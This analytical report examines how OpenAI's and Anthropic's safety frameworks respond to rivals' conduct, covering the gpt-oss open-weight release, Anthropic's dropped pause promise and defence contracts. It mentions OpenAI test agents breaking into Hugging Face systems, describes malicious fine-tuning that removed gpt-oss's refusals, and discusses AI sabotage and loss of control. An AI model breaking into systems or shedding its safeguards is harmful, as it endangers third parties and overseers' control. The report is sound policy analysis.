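If six developers in turn each raise the risk by 5%, each can truthfully report that it added only 5%, but together they have raised the risk by 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of it and calls it "risk creep".

A fixed baseline would show the gradual rise in risk. If a regulator allowed total risk to rise no more than 10% above its starting level, the second developer could not make its change, because that would bring the increase to 10.25%. Under the companies' clauses, each developer can instead treat the risk left by the previous one as its starting point.

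Standards could also fall suddenly, because if several companies have similar clauses, one careless developer could give all the others grounds to lower their safeguards at about the same time. In theory, a clause might instead deter the careless developer, as a believable fallback plan can. But OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, and Anthropic wrote only that it "might", so a rival would have little idea what either company would do.

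### Accidents and loss of control

In the simplest version of the example, the number of attackers is fixed and they choose whichever model helps them most. But the number of accidents depends on how many people use a poorly protected model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to one in 100,000 of them each year, harming 100 people. A second company has 50 million users and safeguards that keep the rate to one in a million, so it harms 50. If it lowers its safeguards to the rival's standard, it will harm 500, and the total will rise from 150 to 600. The rival's poor record doesn't offset this increase, because the additional victims weren't using the rival's chatbot.

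This objection is weaker against OpenAI's clause than against the general idea. Section 4.3 covers only the three tracked areas, so it does not allow OpenAI to weaken safeguards on health advice or suicide, which are among the examples Williams and colleagues use.

It does cover AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's concerns include humans losing control of the system. If two independent models each carry a 1% chance of this, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour. The argument from marginal risk is weakest here because it relies on attackers having an equally good alternative, and a loss of control may involve no attacker.

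### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. A month earlier, during a test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to "evolve" the framework and says the company intends to involve external organisations. It gives no date and does not mention the clause on rivals. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for other developers reaching the same capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

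No new version of OpenAI's safety framework seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its new training practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November the company rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its safety framework. The clause of April 2025 therefore appears to be still in force. Since the summer, OpenAI has said it is moving towards stricter safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said the company's new requirements were slowing its releases.

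OpenAI's delay in updating its framework leaves a gap in its rules for the most dangerous models. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. That version requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Section 4.3 also covers Critical models, but it is unclear whether a rival's conduct could justify relaxing the halt. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under that section.

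### What the law allows

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prescribe particular safeguards, so a developer can apparently include a clause about rivals' releases, or add one later, as long as it does so publicly.

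OpenAI sets out how it complies in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection to bring the risk down. The framework's rules for accepting risk and choosing safeguards do not mention weaker safeguards at other companies. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to keep the remaining risk acceptable, which may be the stricter limit. But OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, and rivals could influence that judgement indirectly. The lowest tier of cyber risk includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", which may come to include powerful open-weight models.

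The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats security and safety measures separately. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6 as allowing a company to compare its model with open-weight models when it sets its security measures. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if an equally capable model is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, so the uncertainty is probably not just an outsider's misreading.

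A developer that follows its own framework may still be liable for harm. If a company installs a safeguard and later weakens it because of a rival, it will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Arguing that the harm would have happened anyway may not help either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The brief offers this as an analogy, without a full legal analysis.

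General laws can also apply to a developer without reference to its framework. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The case may lead a court to consider whether similar problems at other companies are a defence, though it does not concern the clause on rivals.

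## OpenAI's open-weight release after DeepSeek R1, 2025

Clauses about rivals matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot tighten the safeguards on a model that other people have already downloaded. In August 2025, after DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a strong model, OpenAI released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. It also published the tests that informed its decision, including comparisons with rivals' models.

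### Why open weights are contested

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and add a filter when it finds a gap. It can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker could also train gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Before the model's release, they trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

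Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a release that its developer could not take back. After its release, the image generator turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

Supporters of open weights value the same freedom to copy and modify. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that businesses want the flexibility and transparency of open models for many uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost limit what people can use. A developer can't easily offer these benefits while keeping control of the model.

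OpenAI had faced this problem in 2019 with its text-generating model GPT-2. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse, and then released larger versions in stages. In August, about six months after the announcement, two researchers from Brown University published a replication of the full-size model. OpenAI released the original in November.

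### From R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems step by step. On 31 January Altman answered questions on Reddit, including one about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority" (full reply in Willison, 2025). Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that he also said in that session that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years.

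Altman promised an open-weight reasoning model on 31 March. He postponed it twice, citing safety only the second time. In June he attributed the delay to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, according to ActuIA. In July, days before the new launch date, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

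DeepSeek was probably not the only cause, but R1 seems to have made an existing commercial argument for open models more urgent. The insiders who spoke to Fortune also pointed to customers' demand for open models and to OpenAI's shrinking lead, which made a wholly closed approach harder to justify. Altman linked the smaller lead to DeepSeek, and he promised an open-weight model about two months after R1's release.

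OpenAI only partly matched DeepSeek. It released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but kept its strongest models closed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described the company as keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open models had often estimated harm by measuring how frequently the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this missed the main danger, since a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they modified gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

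The imagined attacker has technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, the team trained the model to stop refusing requests and to use a web browser, and also trained it on specialised data. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text.

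Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba. They also used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference, because OpenAI had already judged it below the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. In biology, that threshold depends on how much a model helps novices.

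### Biology

The modified model answered written questions well but did worse at finding faults in laboratory work. The table combines the model's results with the scores OpenAI collected from human experts.

| Test | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Within the margin of error of all three |
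| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Above the first, below the second | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | 42% for the median expert | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Significantly better than all three |

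The modified model scored one percentage point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the rest, but OpenAI's model card reports a higher score for o3 on that test. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point gap means little in any case.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison, so OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and concluded that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The finding that gpt-oss added little in biology therefore depends partly on OpenAI's own comparisons.

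One experiment tested whether limiting the biology data used to train gpt-oss had worked as a safeguard, one that an attacker could not simply train away. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. If this had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. It did about as well, so the reductions provided no measurable protection, though more thorough removal may still help.

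### Cybersecurity

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On capture-the-flag challenges for professionals, the modified version scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

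The team also used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Every model scored zero without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, and specialised training did little to correct them. These results are reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but they suggest that attackers could gain a lot from later open models that are simply better at long tasks.

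### What the comparison can establish

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity even after the modifications. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not need the clause that lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's release, because that clause covers models that reach High or Critical.

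The study supports the absolute reason fairly well. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and reported results that did not make its data filtering look good. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that the scores probably understate what the model could do with better tools. A company that tests a model before release also has to anticipate techniques that others invent later.

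It is also unclear how close the model came to High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an early version of the method and noted that o3 had already exceeded the experts' scores on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Performance on ProtocolQA therefore seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High. Outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, since removing it would have left a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts.

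METR urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the test scores but can't check OpenAI's claim that the model stayed below the thresholds.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six most urgent recommendations. But the review was narrow, because METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

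The review also left out attackers who benefit from the work of someone better funded. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a more capable model without paying for that training.

The relative reason is harder to assess. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival models, so they probably underestimated the worst those models could do. This makes the comparison cautious, because gpt-oss would appear to add less if the rivals were fully modified too. But the comparison may understate the danger in other ways. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that test scores do not capture how easy a model is to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with similar scores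 needs much more equipment, gpt-oss could still give more people access to the same knowledge.

The baseline of open-weight models that OpenAI compared gpt-oss against also changed during testing. At first the company mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared partway through, and OpenAI cites their progress in concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. New rival models could therefore make the release look less significant without any change to gpt-oss itself. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

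This could lead to the "boiling frog" problem that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on TroubleshootingBench and each new release beats the last by 4 points. The fifth new model would score 40%, above the experts' 36.4%, although no single advance was large. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

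### DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta

DeepSeek published much less about safety when it released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's system card, where developers usually report them. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to find out whether a model is dangerous before they publish its weights.

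Rivals can download V3.2 and test it themselves, as OpenAI did with R1-0528, so they can learn what the model can do even if DeepSeek doesn't tell them. But they can test it only after its release, when the results can no longer prevent the harm. The release also gives American companies an argument for taking less care, which Transformer put as a question: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" By Transformer's own assessment, however, V3.2 is probably harmless, so it does not yet support that argument.

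Meta published the weights of its Llama models, kept a later model, Muse Spark, closed, and then published the weights of another, Muse Glimmer. This sequence does not show how much rivals influenced either change in approach. Keeping Muse Spark closed did not retrieve the copies of Llama that people already had.

### How far open models lag

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a capability out of attackers' hands only until open models catch up. In July 2025, Phillips wrote in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that OpenAI's closed models remained months ahead. Five months later, DeepSeek rated its own V3.2 slightly behind the leading American models, according to Transformer.

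OpenAI's study allows a rough estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models in biology. On the tests run with SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. This probably understates the lag, because OpenAI applied its own advanced training to gpt-oss and compared it with o3 rather than ChatGPT Agent, a more capable closed system that it had begun treating as High in biology in July 2025.

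The margin that made gpt-oss acceptable may not have lasted long. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

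### What OpenAI had said beforehand

OpenAI had not said before R1 that it would publish weights if a rival did, and Altman's remark in January was a response to R1's release. But the company announced its change of strategy months before acting on it, whereas the public learned of Google's lower standards in 2023 from leaks.

In July, OpenAI made the release conditional on more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, but it did not say what result would lead it to cancel. OpenAI had published a firmer standard, the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, before it finished testing gpt-oss. It reported that the model stayed below that threshold, then released it as promised. The published evidence is consistent with OpenAI's account, but only OpenAI knows which scores would have changed its decision.

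## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, February 2026

OpenAI could release gpt-oss without relaxing its safety framework because it judged the model was below the relevant thresholds. Anthropic expected to face a harder choice and rewrote its framework in advance. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the US defence secretary was also pressing Anthropic that week to relax its limits on military use, but that dispute concerned its usage policies.

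### What Anthropic had promised

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and meant for more capable models, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

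The promise had an exception for dangerous conduct by rivals, and Anthropic widened that exception in 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund point out that this "escape clause" appeared in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description supports those who had understood the promise as unconditional.

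The old policy did affect what Anthropic built. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

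| Capability | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping better-resourced teams to make novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for stronger attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
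| Sabotage by AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development closely and publish its findings | A strong argument covering outside attackers, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

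Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level and could lower it if rivals did not keep up. It now starts lower and will go higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

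### Three duties that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy sets out when a competitor's position creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
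| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" that the competitor has put it in place | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

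The two duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is apparently the latest version, gives two alternative tests. Anthropic's models would qualify if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

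In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count, however much they contributed.

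A model could therefore help novices make biological weapons without triggering either duty to delay. Anthropic has separately promised to keep its ASL-3 protections on such a model. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise.

### A close race with a careless rival

Appendix A does not commit Anthropic to pause in the situation where such a promise would set Anthropic back most, when a less careful rival is close behind. If Anthropic were about to finish a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards were two months behind, Anthropic would not have a clear lead, so it would not have to wait for a strong argument that its model is safe. It would not have to match its more careful competitors either, because that duty applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. It might have to copy a better safeguard from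 one of them, but it would not have to delay while doing so.

The new policy allows Anthropic to continue with a dangerous model even if no competitor has released a comparable or better one, because the prospect that a competitor will soon develop one means Anthropic has no clear lead. The Indian Express summarised this too narrowly, as applying if a competitor had already released such a model.

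It would also be hard to establish that every competitor is careful. To be 90% sure that three competitors are all careful, Anthropic must be about 97% sure of each, if its judgements about them are independent (0.97³ ≈ 0.91). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. When evidence about rivals is lacking, neither duty to delay now applies, whereas the old policy's duty to pause would have stayed in place.

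Even a clear lead may not keep the duty in force for long, because a pause uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and considers any lead under three months insignificant. If its rivals continue at the same pace, it can pause for about six months before the duty lapses, whether or not it has solved the safety problem.

In a close race, Anthropic would still have procedural duties, which make it harder to go ahead quietly but do not require it to wait. If it judged the industry-wide risk to be high and justified going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and the steps it had taken to encourage regulation. If that argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the Risk Report, a decision normally made by the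 chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

On 2 April, after readers had asked for clarification, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which added that the commitments in Appendix A do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says this was already true under version 3.0. The addition specifies no conditions that would require a pause, so Anthropic remains free to pause but outsiders cannot hold it to doing so. Anthropic used that kind of discretion in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

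### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". PC Gamer and Futurism quoted these remarks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

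Anthropic had also found its thresholds less useful than it expected. It had hoped that crossing one would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that paused on evidence this ambiguous might look alarmist, and its rivals could take its customers and investors.

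Some of the safeguards may also have been unachievable. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

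Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, adds that the old policy distorted the company's own assessments. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it might then have to install very costly safeguards or pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he does not think it led to unreasonable decisions. His doubts about acting alone were not new in 2026, since the primer on if-then commitments he had written for the Carnegie Endowment suggested escape clauses.

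The argument about incentives seems stronger than the argument about collective action. A company that can admit to a danger without having to shut down is more likely to admit it, and the public benefits from the admission even if the company continues. The collective-action argument depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than its rivals. If it matches a careless rival's speed, it may have to give up some of the precautions that made its presence at the frontier valuable. Anthropic also profits from continuing, which is a reason to ask for better evidence that continuing makes the world safer. That evidence is hard to produce because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had paused.

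### What critics think was lost

Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that people relied on this when choosing where to work. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

Another objection is that Anthropic applies the new conditions itself. It decides whether its lead is "significant", whether the evidence about rivals is "strong" and whether its own safety argument is good enough. An outside organisation must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review since April. All staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the complete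 reports until July, when Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees. The rest still receive a version with minimal redactions.

The change may also give other companies less reason to hold back. Suppose company B is in the assurance game, where it holds back only if it thinks Anthropic is more than 50% likely to do the same, and a third company, C, has only a 40% chance of taking strong precautions. In a close race, Anthropic has no duty to delay if C doesn't take those precautions, so the duty has at most a 40% chance of applying. B might then deploy even though both it and Anthropic would have preferred to hold back. An unconditional promise from Anthropic could have prevented this, provided B believed it.

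B might not have believed Anthropic's promise to pause. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason they worry less than others about the loss of the promise. If all the leading companies were careful, Appendix A might reassure Anthropic's rivals more than the old policy did, because in it Anthropic says it will at least match their precautions. But the rivals would need to show Anthropic strong evidence of those precautions, and companies often keep the details secret.

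Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would also have been a credible sign to governments that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies deployment. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared that the more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

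### GovAI researchers' mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

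They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without similar transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding measures, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

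Their overall judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy, and there is some early evidence on that. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company completed a goal due by January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards and compared it with the work of outsiders paid to do the same. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also planned, in its Roadmap of 19 October, a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Anthropic is therefore meeting at least some of its goals, but it chose them and judges its own progress. None of them yet tests whether it would accept a serious commercial loss.

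### Candour or breach?

Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had occurred. In version 3.0, it says that one developer pausing while others go ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen", but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also says in the announcement that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher safety levels.

The timing supports Anthropic's claim to candour, since the company could have kept a popular promise until a model was ready for release and then abandoned it under pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he still considers the promises broken, because people had relied on them, and he expects the change to make future cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments.

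Both judgements are reasonable. Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy, since it had always been able to revise the policy and no pause had come due. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because the developer is supposed to keep it when pausing becomes hard. Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached, which disappointed an expectation it had helped to create. Its openness about the withdrawal reduced the harm, since governments and employees could adjust their plans, but they still lost the commitment they had been given.

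Anthropic had stated its condition beforehand, in far more detail than Google or Microsoft had in 2023. How far the condition was from being met is less certain. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

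It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. Anthropic changed the stated policy first, and this change was made openly, unlike the earlier edit to its pause commitment that *Silent Revision* describes. But Anthropic announced version 3.0 only on the day it took effect. The current rules still allow same-day notice. The board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic need only publish the new text by its effective date. A competitor that relies on Appendix A could learn that a duty has been withdrawn on the day Anthropic stops being bound by it.

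## Military use without company limits: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, 2026

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to remove two limits on how the US military could use its models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted every AI supplier to permit "any lawful use". A supplier that accepts this term can object to illegal acts but can't forbid anything the law allows. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the department's terms, OpenAI signed an agreement that it said preserved similar limits, and Google reached its own agreement later in 2026.

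### Anthropic's two exceptions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputed these facts in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

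In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to other suppliers with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

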